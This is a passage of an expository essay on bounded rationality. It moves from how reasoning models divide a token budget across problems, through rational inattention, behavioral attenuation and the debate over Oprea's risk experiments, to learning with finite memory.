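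Wang and colleagues also ran each model on every problem separately, five times at each of several budget levels, to see how well it had divided its budget. From its success rates, they calculated how to divide the same total to get the largest number of correct answers. This is also a knapsack problem, with tokens or actions as the weight and expected correct answers as the value. In 72 comparisons across models, subjects, budgets and settings, the calculated division scored higher than the model's own in 71 and equalled it in the other. Without tools, the models solved an average of 1.16 fewer of the six problems than they would have with the calculated division.

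No agent could have used this division, because it requires knowing beforehand how much extra effort will help on each problem. Picking the best of many success rates, each based on five runs, also favours lucky results. Wang and colleagues add a simpler comparison, which splits the budget equally between the six problems. With the larger budget and no tools, the equal split did better than the model's own choices for four of the six models in the detailed results, although the abstract gives the number as three. This comparison also favours the equal split, since it counts a problem as solved if any one of the model's separate attempts succeeded with little enough effort.

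The order of the problems provides evidence that doesn't rely on hindsight. Wang and colleagues shuffled the problems, so the first was no more worthwhile than the last. Without tools, every model was less accurate on the sixth problem than on the first at both budgets. With the smaller budget, models spent between 21% and 53% of their output on the first problem, when an equal share would have been 17%. Starting with the first problem does no harm in itself, but staying on it when easier ones remain uses up output that could have gone to them.

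In a further test with tools and the smaller budget, three models had to try every problem briefly before returning to any. This raised all three scores in programming. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, went from 2.60 to 4.10 correct answers. The rule helped one model and hurt the other two in mathematics and in abstract reasoning. Wang and colleagues suggest that a brief attempt is more informative in programming, because running a program shows how close it is to working.

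Training on separate problems may teach a model to write more when a problem is hard, but it does little to teach the model when to move on to another. This would explain how the same kind of model can look resource-rational in Hu and colleagues' task and waste much of its budget in R³-Bench. Greater general ability may not be enough to fix this. Among the models tested, those with similar scores on a broad index of ability differed in how well they divided a budget about as much as those with different scores did.

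### From shared difficulty to shared bounds

An agent with unlimited speed would answer all of these problems immediately, so a solver that takes longer on the harder ones must have some limit. The slowdown doesn't show what that limit is. People can hold only a few things in mind at a time, while a reasoning model can refer back to a trace of many thousands of words, yet to some extent the same problems take both of them longest. This doesn't require similar memories, as long as both work in steps and some problems require more steps than others.

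Problems that are hard for one solver and easy for another are more revealing. Dynamic programming, a standard computer method for the knapsack problem, fills in a table of partial results and takes longer when the table is larger. Murawski and Bossaerts found no sign that people did worse on puzzles with larger tables. They had expected no effect, because they estimated that even the first puzzle's table requires far more working memory than people have. With only eight puzzles, they could easily have missed a weak effect. People did worse when heavier items were also more valuable, which makes it hard to rank items by value per kilogram in one's head. A computer can rank them easily unless the ratios are exactly equal.

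## Why would a rational agent choose partly at random?

People and models make more mistakes on puzzles that take more steps, but a limit on information processing causes mistakes even when there is nothing to calculate, and it makes them look random. A driver who passes the same crowded road sign on two days may take the correct exit on the first and the wrong one on the second. In *Implications of rational inattention*, Christopher Sims (2003) modelled this limit as a channel of finite capacity between an agent's observations and its actions. Economists call the resulting theory rational inattention.

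The theory needs a measure of uncertainty. Suppose you have lost your keys, and the chances are one half that they are in the hall, one quarter in the kitchen, and one eighth each in the car and in your coat. A friend knows where they are but answers only yes or no. If you ask about the hall first, then the kitchen, then the car, you need 1.75 questions on average. This number is the entropy of your beliefs, measured in bits:

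H = −Σ p<sub>i</sub> log<sub>2</sub> p<sub>i</sub>

With four equally likely places, the entropy would be 2 bits. The mutual information between two things is the average amount by which learning one reduces the entropy of the other. If rain and dry weather are equally likely, the weather has 1 bit of entropy. A forecast that is right 73% of the time reduces this to 0.84 bits, so it carries 0.16 bits of information about the weather. A forecast that is right 98% of the time carries 0.86 bits.

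### Paying for information

Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2015), applied Sims's idea to choices between separate options. Their agent can study the world in any way before it acts, but each nat of information (about 1.44 bits) reduces its utility by λ. The agent never acquires information that won't affect its action, so the amount it acquires equals the mutual information between the state of the world and its action.

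Write p(a|s) for the chance that the agent takes action a in state s, v(a,s) for what the action is then worth, and p(a) for the action's average chance over all states, which we can call its habitual chance. If the agent makes a slightly more likely in state s, its expected payoff rises in proportion to v(a,s) and its information cost in proportion to λ ln[p(a|s)/p(a)]. When the agent is doing as well as it can, the difference

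v(a,s) − λ ln[p(a|s) / p(a)]

is the same for every action it might take in that state. Otherwise it would gain by making one action a little more likely and another a little less. Solving for p(a|s) gives

p(a|s) = p(a) e<sup>v(a,s)/λ</sup> / Σ<sub>b</sub> p(b) e<sup>v(b,s)/λ</sup>

The chance of choosing each option is its habitual chance times e<sup>value/λ</sup>, rescaled so that the chances add up to 1. If all the habitual chances are equal, this is the multinomial logit formula, which economists already widely used to describe consumers' choices.

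Some randomness always remains because of the logarithm. As the chance of a wrong action approaches zero, the cost per unit of reducing it further grows without limit while the benefit per unit stays the same, so the agent stops short of certainty. *Random Discrete Adjustment* (2017) also concludes that a cost of information flow necessarily makes the best choice random.

The agent always takes the action with the highest expected payoff given what it has learned, and doesn't deliberately randomize. Its choices look random to an observer who knows the true state because the agent has chosen to gather only imperfect information about that state.

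Suppose there are two equally likely states and two actions, and the agent earns 1 if its action matches the state and 0 otherwise. It is right 98% of the time if λ is 0.25, 88% if λ is 0.5 and 73% if λ is 1. When λ is 1, learning the state for certain would cost 0.69 and leave the agent with 0.31, which is less than the 0.5 it would get by guessing. Being right 73% of the time costs 0.11 and leaves it with 0.62.

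Doubling the payoff has the same effect on the agent's choices as halving λ, so at λ = 1, raising the payoff from 1 to 2 would increase its accuracy from 73% to 88%. An agent with a fixed capacity, as in Sims's original model, follows the same formula within a single decision but can't learn more when more is at stake.

### Habits and ignored options

According to the formula, the more value an error loses, the less often the agent makes it. If λ is 1 and all options have the same habitual chance, the agent chooses an option worth 0.1 less than the best option 90% as often as it chooses the best. It chooses an option worth 3 less 5% as often.

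Habitual chances matter when one state is more likely than the other. Here is how the agent behaves at λ = 1 if it still earns 1 for matching the state:

| Chance of the likelier state | How often the agent takes the favoured action | Right when the likelier state occurs | Right when the other state occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 73% | 73% |
| 60% | 72% | 87% | 52% |
| 70% | 93% | 97% | 16% |
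| 75% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

In the first three rows, the agent is right 73% of the time overall. As one state becomes more likely, the agent gathers less information and chooses the favoured action more often. Once that state's probability is above 73%, the agent gathers no information, because the information worth gathering would leave it 73% sure and it is already surer than that. It then always chooses the favoured action, so an observer might think it had never noticed the other one.

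An agent can ignore an option that is sometimes the best one. In an example from Matějka and McKay, a traveller chooses between a train and two buses. A fast bus is worth 1, a slow bus 0 and the train always 0.5. Suppose one bus is fast and the other slow on 70% of days, both are fast on 15%, and both are slow on 15%. At λ = 0.4 the traveller never takes the train, although it would be the best choice whenever both buses are slow. She does better by attending only to which bus is faster. If the two buses always ran at the same speed, she would treat them as a single option.

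Limited capacity has a similar effect when the options form a continuous scale, as prices do. Jung, Kim and colleagues show in *Discrete Actions in Information-Constrained Decision Problems* that agents then choose from a set of separate values, so they often repeat the same action.

People may often ignore options that are hard to investigate. Hanqi Wang (2026), in *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model*, estimated information costs for workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for short tasks such as transcribing recordings. The costs were close to zero when a posting specified both the task and the amount of work. On average, workers had a 2.6% chance of taking a task, and Wang calculates that this would rise to 12.9% if information costs were zero. The calculation assumes that information costs are proportional to mutual information (the Shannon cost),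 so it is only as reliable as that assumption.

Lucy Lai and Samuel Gershman use the same formula to explain habits, under the name policy compression. A policy is a rule that links situations to actions, and an agent compresses it by ignoring some of the differences between situations. If the agent learns the habitual chances from its own past actions, it will tend to repeat whatever it has done most, even where another action would be better. In the third row of the table, it takes the favoured action 84% of the time when the other one is right. Lai and Gershman found that people favour actions that are often right in other situations, and do so more strongly when they have more situations to remember or less time to respond. Repetition alone is weaker evidence for policy compression, because an agent that strengthened each action whenever it took it would also repeat itself, without weighing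 how much computation its choices require.

### Choosing by random search

Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, arrive at nearly the same formula by thinking about search. Their agent starts with a chance q(x) of picking each option x if it does not deliberate at all. It then picks new chances p(x) to maximise

Σ p(x)U(x) − (1/α) Σ p(x) ln[p(x)/q(x)]

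They call this quantity free energy, after a similar one in physics. The first sum is expected utility. The second measures how far deliberation has moved the agent from its starting point, and a larger α reduces the penalty for moving. The best p(x) is proportional to q(x)e<sup>αU(x)</sup>. This is Matějka and McKay's rule with α in place of 1/λ, except that the starting chances are given in advance and needn't match the agent's average behaviour.

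An agent can follow this rule without comparing all its options. It draws one at random according to q and accepts it with a probability that depends on its utility U. If the highest possible utility is 1, this probability is e<sup>−α(1−U)</sup>. If the agent rejects the option, it draws another. Ortega and colleagues simulated this with a million options whose utilities were the squares of evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1. At α = 10, the agent inspects 19 options on average and gets a utility of 0.89. At α = 20, it inspects 39 and gets 0.95. The search would take no longer with a billion options if their utilities were spread the same way.

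Despite this similarity, an information cost and a search cost can lead to different behaviour. An agent that takes the first option it finds in the top nineteenth also inspects 19 options on average, but it gets 0.95 instead of 0.89. So if the agent is limited by the number of options it can inspect, it should accept the first option above a fixed level, as the car seller does, rather than accept at random. Random acceptance is better only if the formula's information cost describes the agent's actual constraint.

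### Testing the theory

Nobody can directly observe a person's cost of acquiring information. *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition* (Caplin and Dean, 2014) therefore develops a test that assumes almost nothing about this cost except that it is subtracted from the payoff. The experimenter controls the state and records how often a person takes each action in each state.

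A person who chooses information optimally, given its cost, meets two conditions. They use what they learn well enough that they couldn't earn more by consistently replacing one action with another, and they couldn't earn more in total by swapping the information they use in different decisions. Suppose someone facing two equally likely states is right 80% of the time for a prize of €5 but only 70% of the time for a prize of €95. If they swapped how they studied the two problems, the total information cost would be the same and their expected winnings would rise by €9, so no information cost can explain their choices. Caplin and Dean also proved the converse, that if a person's choices meet both conditions, some information cost explains them.

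In *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, Dean and Neligh (2018) applied these conditions to students in New York who looked at screens with 100 red and blue balls. The payoff from each action depended on the number of red balls. The students could take as long as they liked, so anyone willing to count could always be right.

In an experiment by Dean and Neligh, 28 students chose between a sure 50 points and an option B, with each point adding a percentage point to their chance of winning $20. B paid 52 or 55 points if 51 balls on a screen were red, but only 30 or 40 if 49 were. When 51 were red, the students chose B 28% of the time. Dean and Neligh then added an option that paid 100 points if 49 balls were red and nothing if 51 were. This gave students a reason to find out how many balls were red, and those who found 51 had a reason to pick B. When 51 were red, they now chose B 56%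 of the time. This is strong evidence that people adjust how much they learn. If their tastes merely fluctuated, or they always saw the screen with the same amount of noise, an extra option could not make B more popular.

In a second experiment, 52 students only had to decide whether 49 or 51 balls were red. A right answer earned them between 5 and 95 points towards a prize of $40. Accuracy rose from 67% at the lowest reward to 75% at the highest, which rules out a fixed capacity that students always used in full. About 81% of students showed no significant violation of Caplin and Dean's conditions. The test is fairly easy to pass, as Dean and Neligh admit, because the conditions here require only that students do better than chance and don't become less accurate as the reward rises.

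The Shannon cost did much worse. The logit formula predicts that a single person with 67% accuracy at 5 points will be right more than 99% of the time at 40 points. Averaging over people with different costs can be misleading, so Dean and Neligh also compared each student's accuracy at different rewards. In 221 comparisons, accuracy rose significantly less than predicted 66 times and significantly more only 8 times.

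Two further experiments tested two properties of the Shannon cost. Dean, Andrew Caplin and John Leahy later proved that these properties single it out within a broad class of cost functions. The first is that a modest change in how likely the states are doesn't change how sure the agent is when it acts, as in the first three rows of the table above. The second is that only payoffs matter. If 49 and 41 red balls call for the same action and pay the same, the agent should be equally accurate in both cases, because it can ask any question it likes and so asks only whether most of the balls are red.

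The results partly supported the first property. Among students who should have stopped learning when one state became likely enough, about 30% always took the favoured action, compared with at most 13% of those who should have gone on learning. The results clearly contradicted the second property. When students had to judge which colour was in the majority, their accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points with each ball further from 50. Dewan and Neligh found the same kind of failure in another perceptual task.

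Dean and Neligh got a much better fit with costs that make neighbouring states harder to tell apart and let accuracy rise more slowly with the reward. They reached the same conclusions in the version they published in 2023.

### Information without computation

A deeper objection to the Shannon cost is that it counts information but not the work of obtaining it. The answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether the host with 100 possible guests can meet all his conditions, contains at most one bit. Its Shannon cost is therefore no higher than that of learning the result of a fair coin toss. A remote digit of π would have a Shannon cost of zero, because an agent that knows everything that follows from its beliefs is already certain of it. An agent limited only by the Shannon cost can therefore do things that no fast agent can.

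Sims (2005), in *Rational inattention*, recognised part of this problem. The head of a drug company might approve a clinical trial, have a focus group compare two packages, or step outside to see whether it is raining. Each action yields one bit if its two possible answers are equally likely, but treating all three as equally demanding would not be useful. Sims therefore applies the measure only to information that is freely available and that a person only has to take in, such as share prices in a newspaper.

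Engh (2026), in *Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics*, points out a similar gap. A person choosing health insurance may be unsure both what each plan covers and which health risks she will face. One adviser investigates both questions, while another already knows about her health, and each then recommends a single plan. The two recommendations may be equally informative, although the first took more work. The Shannon cost does not reflect that extra work, because it depends only on how much the final message reveals.

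Even when information is visible, an agent has to work out what deserves attention. *A check for rational inattention* (2024) reports that people with less time deviated from rational inattention, and that a simple intervention improved how they divided their attention. In *Is Attention Produced Optimally?*, Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues (2023) asked people what they would pay to make a task easier. People offered more when accuracy earned them more, but the increase was smaller than it would have been if they had known their own attention costs, and feedback didn't necessarily correct this. These results cast doubt on the assumption that people make the best use of limited attention, whatever attention costs them.

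The Shannon measure is easier to defend as a minimum, because any mechanism connecting an agent's senses to its actions must carry at least as much information as the actions reveal about the world. It is therefore a good description of a limit on seeing or communicating, but a poor description of a limit on thinking.

### Which predictions survive

Caplin and Dean's test allows an agent to make mistakes, but not to get worse at the same task when the reward rises. Random choice requires further assumptions. Suppose the agent could only learn the whole truth, with a fixed amount of effort, or learn nothing. It would either always be right or always take the same action, and an observer who knew the state could predict every choice. The observer could also predict the choices of an agent that can only sort states into groups without error, like a shopper who checks which aisle a product is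 in but not its price. She makes the same mistakes every time. Random choice follows if the agent can gather noisy information and removing the last doubt takes more effort than it is worth.

The exact logit formula depends on Shannon's cost of information. Bloedel, Denti and Pomatto (2026), in *Modeling information acquisition*, derive the best choices for a much larger class of costs that includes Shannon's. In this class, another function can replace the exponential, and an option's weight in the formula no longer has to equal its average chance of being chosen. Some of these costs make accuracy rise more slowly with the stakes, as it did in Dean and Neligh's experiment. Others make similar states harder to tell apart, so a harmful confusion between two similar states can be more common than a less harmful one between very different states. The prediction that more harmful errors are rarer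 therefore holds only when the errors are equally hard to avoid.

In Engh's model, habit still draws the agent towards the kinds of option it meets most often, but the agent no longer ignores any kind entirely. It must also find out what each option is. As long as this takes some effort, it sometimes ends up with each kind of option it could meet, including kinds that are worse than another in every state. It chooses these unknowingly, because ruling them out completely would take too much effort.

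Random choices alone are also poor evidence that an agent is limiting how much information it gathers. In *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention*, Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2020) prove that, when prior beliefs are held fixed, suitable information costs can reproduce the choices of any agent in a standard family of models where the agent knows its options perfectly but its tastes vary at random. To tell the two kinds of agent apart, an observer has to change something about the choice, as Dean and Neligh did when they added an option and B became more popular.

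## Why would a bounded agent respond too little to what matters?

When information takes effort to acquire, an agent makes mistakes that look random. If the agent knows that its judgments are unreliable, it can make the mistakes smaller by moving each judgment towards a sensible default. But it then responds too weakly when circumstances change. Economists call this weak response attenuation.

Take a translator who chooses her own hours. Suppose her best week has one hour of work for every euro of her hourly rate, so 10 hours at €10 and 30 hours at €30. She knows the rate but not this rule. When a client offers a rate, she imagines the week and arrives at an estimate, which is right on average but has a random error with variance σ<sub>a</sub>². Before she hears the rate, her best guess is a default of 20 hours, and she thinks the right number is normally distributed around it with variance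 σ<sub>0</sub>². By Bayes' rule, she should work

λ · estimate + (1 − λ) · default, where λ = σ<sub>0</sub>² / (σ<sub>0</sub>² + σ<sub>a</sub>²)

If the two variances are equal, λ is one half, and she works an average of 15 hours a week at €10 and 25 at €30. The higher rate adds 10 hours to her average week, half of the 20 it should add.

She would do worse without the default. Suppose both standard deviations are 10 hours. Her average squared error is 100 if she acts on her raw estimates, and also 100 if she ignores them and always works 20 hours. Giving the estimate and the default equal weight reduces it to 50.

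Noise causes attenuation only if a translator also relies on a default that changes less with her rate than her best choice does. If she acted on her raw estimates, her hours would be erratic but would still average 10 at €10 and 30 at €30. An agent that makes the best use of a noisy estimate will rely on a default, but so might an agent that simply sticks to its habits, and their average behaviour can look the same.

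### Where the noise comes from

In this model, from *Behavioral Attenuation* by Enke, Graeber and colleagues (2025), the translator reads the rate correctly but has trouble working out how to respond. The noise could also enter earlier, when an agent takes in the numbers. Mel Win Khaw, Ziang Li and Michael Woodford proposed in 2021 that people represent amounts of money imprecisely on a logarithmic scale, where €10 is as far from €20 as €100 is from €200.

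Suppose someone with such a scale can have €10 for sure or an even chance of a larger prize, and wants only the highest average payoff. She shifts her estimates of both amounts towards the size she usually meets. If λ is one half, this halves the distance between them on the logarithmic scale, so a prize four times the sure amount typically seems only twice as large. The prize must therefore be €40 before she gambles half the time, although the two options have the same average payoff when it is €20. She is only allowing for her imprecise sense of the numbers, but an observer would conclude that she dislikes risk.

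Neither model explains why some problems produce more noise than others. Gabaix and Graeber (2024) offer an answer in *The Complexity of Economic Decisions*. They treat thinking as a kind of production, with mental effort as the input and a good decision as the output. A problem is complex if effort is unproductive in it. Each problem has components, such as the prices and incomes that affect the best choice. Component i has a difficulty c<sub>i</sub> and a share s<sub>i</sub> of the total importance, and the agent divides its effort between the components as well as it can. The complexity of the whole problem is then

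C = (Σ s<sub>i</sub><sup>1/α</sup> c<sub>i</sub><sup>(α−1)/α</sup>)<sup>α/(α−1)</sup>

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the returns to effort diminish. If the components are equally important and equally difficult, C is their number times the difficulty of one. Two such components of difficulty 1 give a complexity of 2. If one of them has 90% of the importance and α is one half, the complexity is only 1.22, because the agent can concentrate on that one. An amount of effort that would solve a single component perfectly then achieves 91% of the possible improvement, compared with 71% when the two components matter equally.

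More complexity means larger errors and more attenuation, so the theory predicts which changes people will respond to least. If your income rises permanently by $1 a year, you can spend $1 more each year. If it rises only once, you also have to decide how many years to spread the money over. To respond well to a new interest rate, you also need to know how willing you are to postpone spending. People's responses should therefore fall further short of the ideal agent's when interest rates change than when income changes. In a first set of experiments on such decisions, Gabaix and Graeber found that the problems their formula ranks as more complex seemed harder to people and took them longer. People also made larger errors on these problems and responded less to changes in them.

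### Why sensitivity is higher near simple cases

Some decisions are easy even when similar ones are hard. If a client offers no pay, the translator doesn't need to weigh money against leisure to know that she should work no hours. Her decision has no noise, so λ is 1. As the rate rises, she has to weigh the two more carefully, so the noise grows and λ falls.

Suppose λ falls to 0.9 at a rate of €1 and to one half at €20, then stays at one half. The translator works no hours at a rate of zero and an average of 2.9 hours at €1 (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20), so the first euro adds 2.9 hours. Going from €20 to €21 adds only half an hour. The ideal response is one hour in both cases, so she reacts too strongly near the simple case of a zero rate and too weakly far from it. Economists have long known that people's responses often weaken away from natural boundaries, such as a price of zero or a probability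 of 100%, and call this diminishing sensitivity. They usually treat it as a feature of people's tastes, but it can also arise because problems get harder away from the boundary.

An agent that moves its answers towards a default can also overreact to news. Suppose someone raises her estimate from 50% to about 65% after almost any hint. She overreacts if the hint is right 55% of the time and underreacts if it is right 95% of the time. Attenuation is therefore different from general underreaction to news, which limited memory can also cause.

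### Evidence from 31 experiments

Enke and colleagues looked for these patterns in 31 online experiments with about 8,200 people and 89,000 decisions. Each experiment repeated one decision, usually eleven times, each time varying one number that should affect it. In one experiment, people chose how many tedious tasks to do at different rates of pay. In another, they decided how much money to save at different interest rates. In a third, they divided training time between two horses after learning what share of each horse's prize money they would get.

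After each decision, people stated how certain they were that it was their best one, usually within a small margin. For instance, someone who chose 12 tasks said how likely it was that their best choice lay between 11 and 13. The remaining probability is their cognitive uncertainty. In the model, this uncertainty rises with the noise, so people who report more of it should respond less to what matters.

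People responded less when their cognitive uncertainty was higher in 28 of the 30 main experiments (93%), and the relationship was statistically significant at the 10% level or better in 26 of them. The effects in the two exceptions were tiny. On average, the response fell by a third as cognitive uncertainty rose from 0 to 50%. For the tedious tasks, it fell by 87%.

Eight of the experiments had a correct answer. In all eight, people responded too weakly to maximize their earnings, and larger mistakes went with higher cognitive uncertainty (a correlation of 0.31). This matters because in the other experiments a weak response might just be what people want. For example, someone may have good reason to work about the same hours at any wage.

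The direction of the errors also fits the model. In 26 experiments, uncertain people made higher choices than confident people when the best choice was low, and lower choices when it was high. If uncertainty only made people cautious, their choices should have shifted in one direction.

The drop in responsiveness with uncertainty came mostly from differences between decisions rather than between people. When Enke and colleagues replaced the uncertainty of each decision with each person's average, the drop shrank from 33% to 9%. Median uncertainty was at or near zero in most of the cases they had named in advance as simple, and it rose with distance from those cases. The average response tended to be weaker where median uncertainty was higher (a correlation of −0.48).

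People who click at random also seem unresponsive. Enke and colleagues turned away the 19% of candidates who twice failed a set of comprehension questions. Random clicking also wouldn't explain why people were much more certain of their answers in the simple cases. But nobody assigned people their level of uncertainty, so the experiments show that uncertainty is correlated with weak responses but don't prove that it causes them.

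### Where attenuation stops

The 31st experiment tested a case where the right response is zero. People could accept or reject a lottery, and could find out whether it would pay by checking some equations. Anyone who checked should accept exactly when the lottery would pay, so changing the amounts should make no difference. Here uncertain people responded to the amounts no less than confident ones. Enke and colleagues suggest that people often know which way to respond but not how much. If the right response is tiny or zero, they may respond too much. For the same reason, the experiments have no bearing on framing effects, where people respond to a change of wording that shouldn't matter. The experiments also varied only one visible number at a time, which left little room for memory or selective attention.

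Raising the rewards tenfold in five of the experiments changed neither uncertainty nor attenuation significantly. If people chose how carefully to think by weighing effort against reward, higher rewards should have strengthened their responses. Higher rewards did make Dean and Neligh's students more accurate, but those students could count the balls. More effort may not help someone who has no method for finding their best choice. The rewards in the five experiments were also modest, even after the increase.

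Comparing different values may help more. In two follow-up experiments, people first considered what they would do if the number was very small or very large, and saw those answers again when they made their real decisions. This made them respond more strongly to the number in decisions about training horses, but not in decisions about saving money.

### Are attitudes to risk a kind of attenuation?

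People typically value a 10% chance of $25 at more than its average payoff of $2.50, and a 90% chance at less than $22.50. With losses, they pay too much to escape a small risk and gamble too readily to avoid a likely loss. Psychologists call this the fourfold pattern. People also tend to be loss averse, turning down a 50-50 bet unless the possible gain is well above the possible loss. Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory (1979) describes both patterns by assuming that people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones, and that losses count for more than gains.

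Attenuation could produce the fourfold pattern by itself. The value of a lottery is obvious when the chance of winning is zero or 100%, and in between people may move their answers towards the middle. Enke and colleagues point out that people can seem to overweight or underweight the same small chance, depending on the question. If you ask how much money is as good as a 10% chance of $25, they may answer $5, as if 10% seemed larger to them than it is. But if you ask what chance of $25 is as good as $2.50, they may answer 20%, as if small chances seemed smaller. A pull towards the middle of the scale they are answering on can explain both answers, but a fixed way of weighting probabilities can't.

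Ryan Oprea, one of Enke's co-authors, tested this idea by removing the risk. In Oprea (2024), *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, people valued sets of 100 boxes. In one set, 90 boxes held $25 each and 10 were empty. As a lottery, the set paid the contents of one random box. As a "mirror", it paid the average of all the boxes, which is $22.50 for certain. Taste for risk can't affect the value of a mirror, so anyone who values this one at more or less than $22.50 is making a mistake that can cost money.

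The 184 people in the main experiment made much the same errors with mirrors as with lotteries. The fourfold pattern was 97% as strong with mirrors, and loss aversion was 80% as strong. People who showed the patterns strongly with lotteries also tended to do so with mirrors (a correlation of 0.62). Oprea concludes that much of what looks like a taste for or against risk is error caused by complexity. The mirror patterns were weaker among university students offered five times the rewards, with the fourfold pattern 82% as strong as with lotteries and loss aversion 54% as strong.

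Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu reanalysed the data and attributed the results to a confusing experiment. According to Wu's (2025) summary, *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper*, 75% of participants made errors on the comprehension questions. The other 25% largely valued mirrors correctly and lotteries as prospect theory predicts. Participants also valued a clearly worse set of boxes above a better one 5 to 10 times as often as in earlier research. Such noisy answers tend towards the middle of the scale. Banki and colleagues argue that this alone can produce the fourfold pattern, loss aversion and the correlation between lotteries and mirrors.

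In his *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu* (2025), Oprea objects that the questions were meant to train people, and that errors fell sharply as people worked through them. He also shows that his critics' result depends on using medians. Among people who made no errors on the questions, the median mirror valuation was at or near the correct amount, but the mean still deviated significantly in the direction of prospect theory in every task. About three quarters of this group's valuation errors went in that direction, and the correlation between lottery and mirror valuations remained.

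Both descriptions of the data can be true. Many people who understood the mirrors valued them correctly, and the rest mostly erred in the same direction. This differs slightly from the shrinkage model, in which everyone who faces the same noise should move part of the way towards the default. If half of the people answer correctly and half pick amounts around the middle of the scale, the average response is also half the ideal one, even though nobody combines an estimate with a default. Because the averages can be the same in both cases, researchers need to look at the spread of individual answers to tell them apart.

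In *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, Peter Wakker (2025) accepts Oprea's basic finding but argues, against Oprea, that the mirrors support prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky never presented their patterns as rational, and they based them partly on general facts about perception, such as how people judge brightness and temperature. On this reading, complexity helps explain why people weight probabilities as they do, but doesn't replace the theory. The disagreement is partly about words, since Oprea uses "preferences" only for what is really good for a person, while most economists use it for whatever people choose. Wakker adds that a first follow-up by Wu didn't find the pattern with mirrors.

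### Removing the confusion

*When Are Decisions Improvable?* (2026), by Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, reports the most careful test so far, with more than 4,000 people. In the risky tasks, people chose between bags of tickets, and a ticket drawn at random determined the payment. In the matching risk-free tasks, every ticket in a bag paid the same amount, written as a formula such as 0.8 × $30. People also filled in a table of what each ticket would pay and how likely it was, so the researchers could tell who had mistaken a risk-free task for a risky one.

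Bernheim and colleagues studied two patterns. The first is risk aversion when little money is at stake. In their main experiment, people chose a sure amount over a gamble 74% of the time, although the gamble was worth more on average in about half of the tasks. The second is the common ratio effect, in which people like the safer option less once it is no longer certain. For example, they may prefer $23 for sure to an 80% chance of $30, but prefer a 16% chance of $30 to a 20% chance of $23. An expected-utility maximiser never switches like this, because dividing both chances by five doesn't change which option is better.

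Among people who weren't confused, both patterns remained strong in the risky tasks and became much weaker in the risk-free ones. This is good evidence that these attitudes to risk are not mainly errors in handling a complicated description. It doesn't settle the dispute about Oprea's results, because Bernheim and colleagues didn't test the fourfold pattern or loss aversion. It also isn't evidence against attenuation in tasks such as training horses, which have correct answers and involve no gamble.

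Bernheim and colleagues' findings raise a problem for using stated confidence to measure noise. When asked why they lacked confidence in a choice, many people said that they might be unlucky or that the options seemed about equally good. Enke and colleagues had tried to prevent answers about luck by checking that people understood the question to be about their own ability to find the best decision. In Bernheim and colleagues' risk-free tasks, as in Enke and colleagues' experiments, low confidence went with weaker responses to a change in the options, but in the risky tasks it went with stronger ones.

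The form of the choice may be part of the reason. People choosing between two options should be least sure when the options are almost equally good, which is also when a small change will reverse the most choices. Enke and colleagues excluded two-option decisions from their test of diminishing sensitivity because responses to them are steepest near indifference.

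## What does a small memory do to beliefs?

An agent can judge each new piece of evidence perfectly and still reach the wrong conclusion because it can't keep track of the earlier ones. Suppose someone keeps tossing a coin that comes up heads either 60% or 40% of the time, with both equally likely in advance. An agent that counts the heads in 100 tosses picks the wrong case about 2% of the time, and with more tosses its error rate falls towards zero. A finite automaton can't do this, because the count eventually exceeds what its memory states can record.

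Hellman and Cover (1970), in *Learning with Finite Memory*, worked out how much this costs. Even if an automaton with m states watches the coin forever, its error rate can't fall below

1 / (γ<sup>(m−1)/2</sup> + 1)

where γ compares the strongest evidence for one case with the strongest evidence for the other. Heads is 1.5 times as likely in the first case as in the second, and tails is 1.5 times as likely in the second, so γ is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. The lowest possible error is then 40% with two states, 16.5% with five and 2.5% with ten. After a billion tosses, a ten-state automaton still does slightly worse than someone who counted 100.

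The limit can be derived by lining up the states from the one that most favours tails to the one that most favours heads. In the long run the automaton must step up between two neighbouring states as often as it steps down, so each step up the line can multiply the odds in favour of the heads coin by at most 2.25. Five states have four steps between them, so the odds at the top are at most 2.25<sup>4</sup>, or about 26, times the odds at the bottom. If the two ends are equally reliable, the odds are about 5 to 1 in favour of the heads coin at the top and 5 to 1 against it at the bottom. Even an automaton that always decided in one of these two states would be wrong 16.5% of the time.

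A small memory can also make a prior belief permanent. Suppose the agent starts 80% sure that the coin favours heads. Hellman and Cover's general formula implies that an agent with two memory states then does best to guess heads whatever it sees, and it is wrong 20% of the time. A third state reduces this only to 19.7%.

### Why the best automaton rarely changes its mind

The obvious five-state automaton moves up one state after heads, moves down one after tails, and stays put when it can go no further. It is wrong 27.5% of the time, because it spends too long in the middle states, where its guess is unreliable. Hellman and Cover's solution is to make the end states hard to leave. At the top, for example, the automaton might ignore 99 tails in 100, chosen at random. The error rate for the coin then depends on the chance of leaving:

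| Chance of leaving an end state after a contrary toss | Long-run error |
|---|---|
| 100% | 27.5% |
| 10% | 18.6% |
| 1% | 16.7% |
| 0% | 30.8% |

An automaton that never leaves an end state is stuck with whichever one it reaches first, so it does no better than a good automaton with three states. Reducing the chance of leaving helps as long as it stays above zero, so this problem has no best automaton. But reducing it also makes the automaton slower. With a 1% chance of leaving, it takes about 400 tosses on average to get from the wrong end state to the right one.

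Randomness can replace a lot of memory. Hellman and Cover (1971) proved in *On Memory Saved by Randomization* that for any number of states there are problems in which every deterministic automaton of that size does little better than guessing, while a randomising one with two states is nearly always right. But Hellman (1972) showed in *The Effects of Randomization on Finite-Memory Decision Schemes* that within any one problem, a fixed number of extra bits makes up for the lack of randomness, however large the memory already is. As Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz (2023) explain in *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory*, a deterministic automaton can wait for a long unbroken run of heads or tails, and it lets most of the evidence pass without changing its guess.

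The limit disappears if the agent has a clock that doesn't use up its memory. Berg and colleagues describe how three states are then enough to bring the error arbitrarily close to zero. The agent changes its guess only after a run of observations that contradict it, and the required run gets longer over time. If the required length grows at the right pace, such runs keep occurring when the guess is wrong but eventually stop when it is right.

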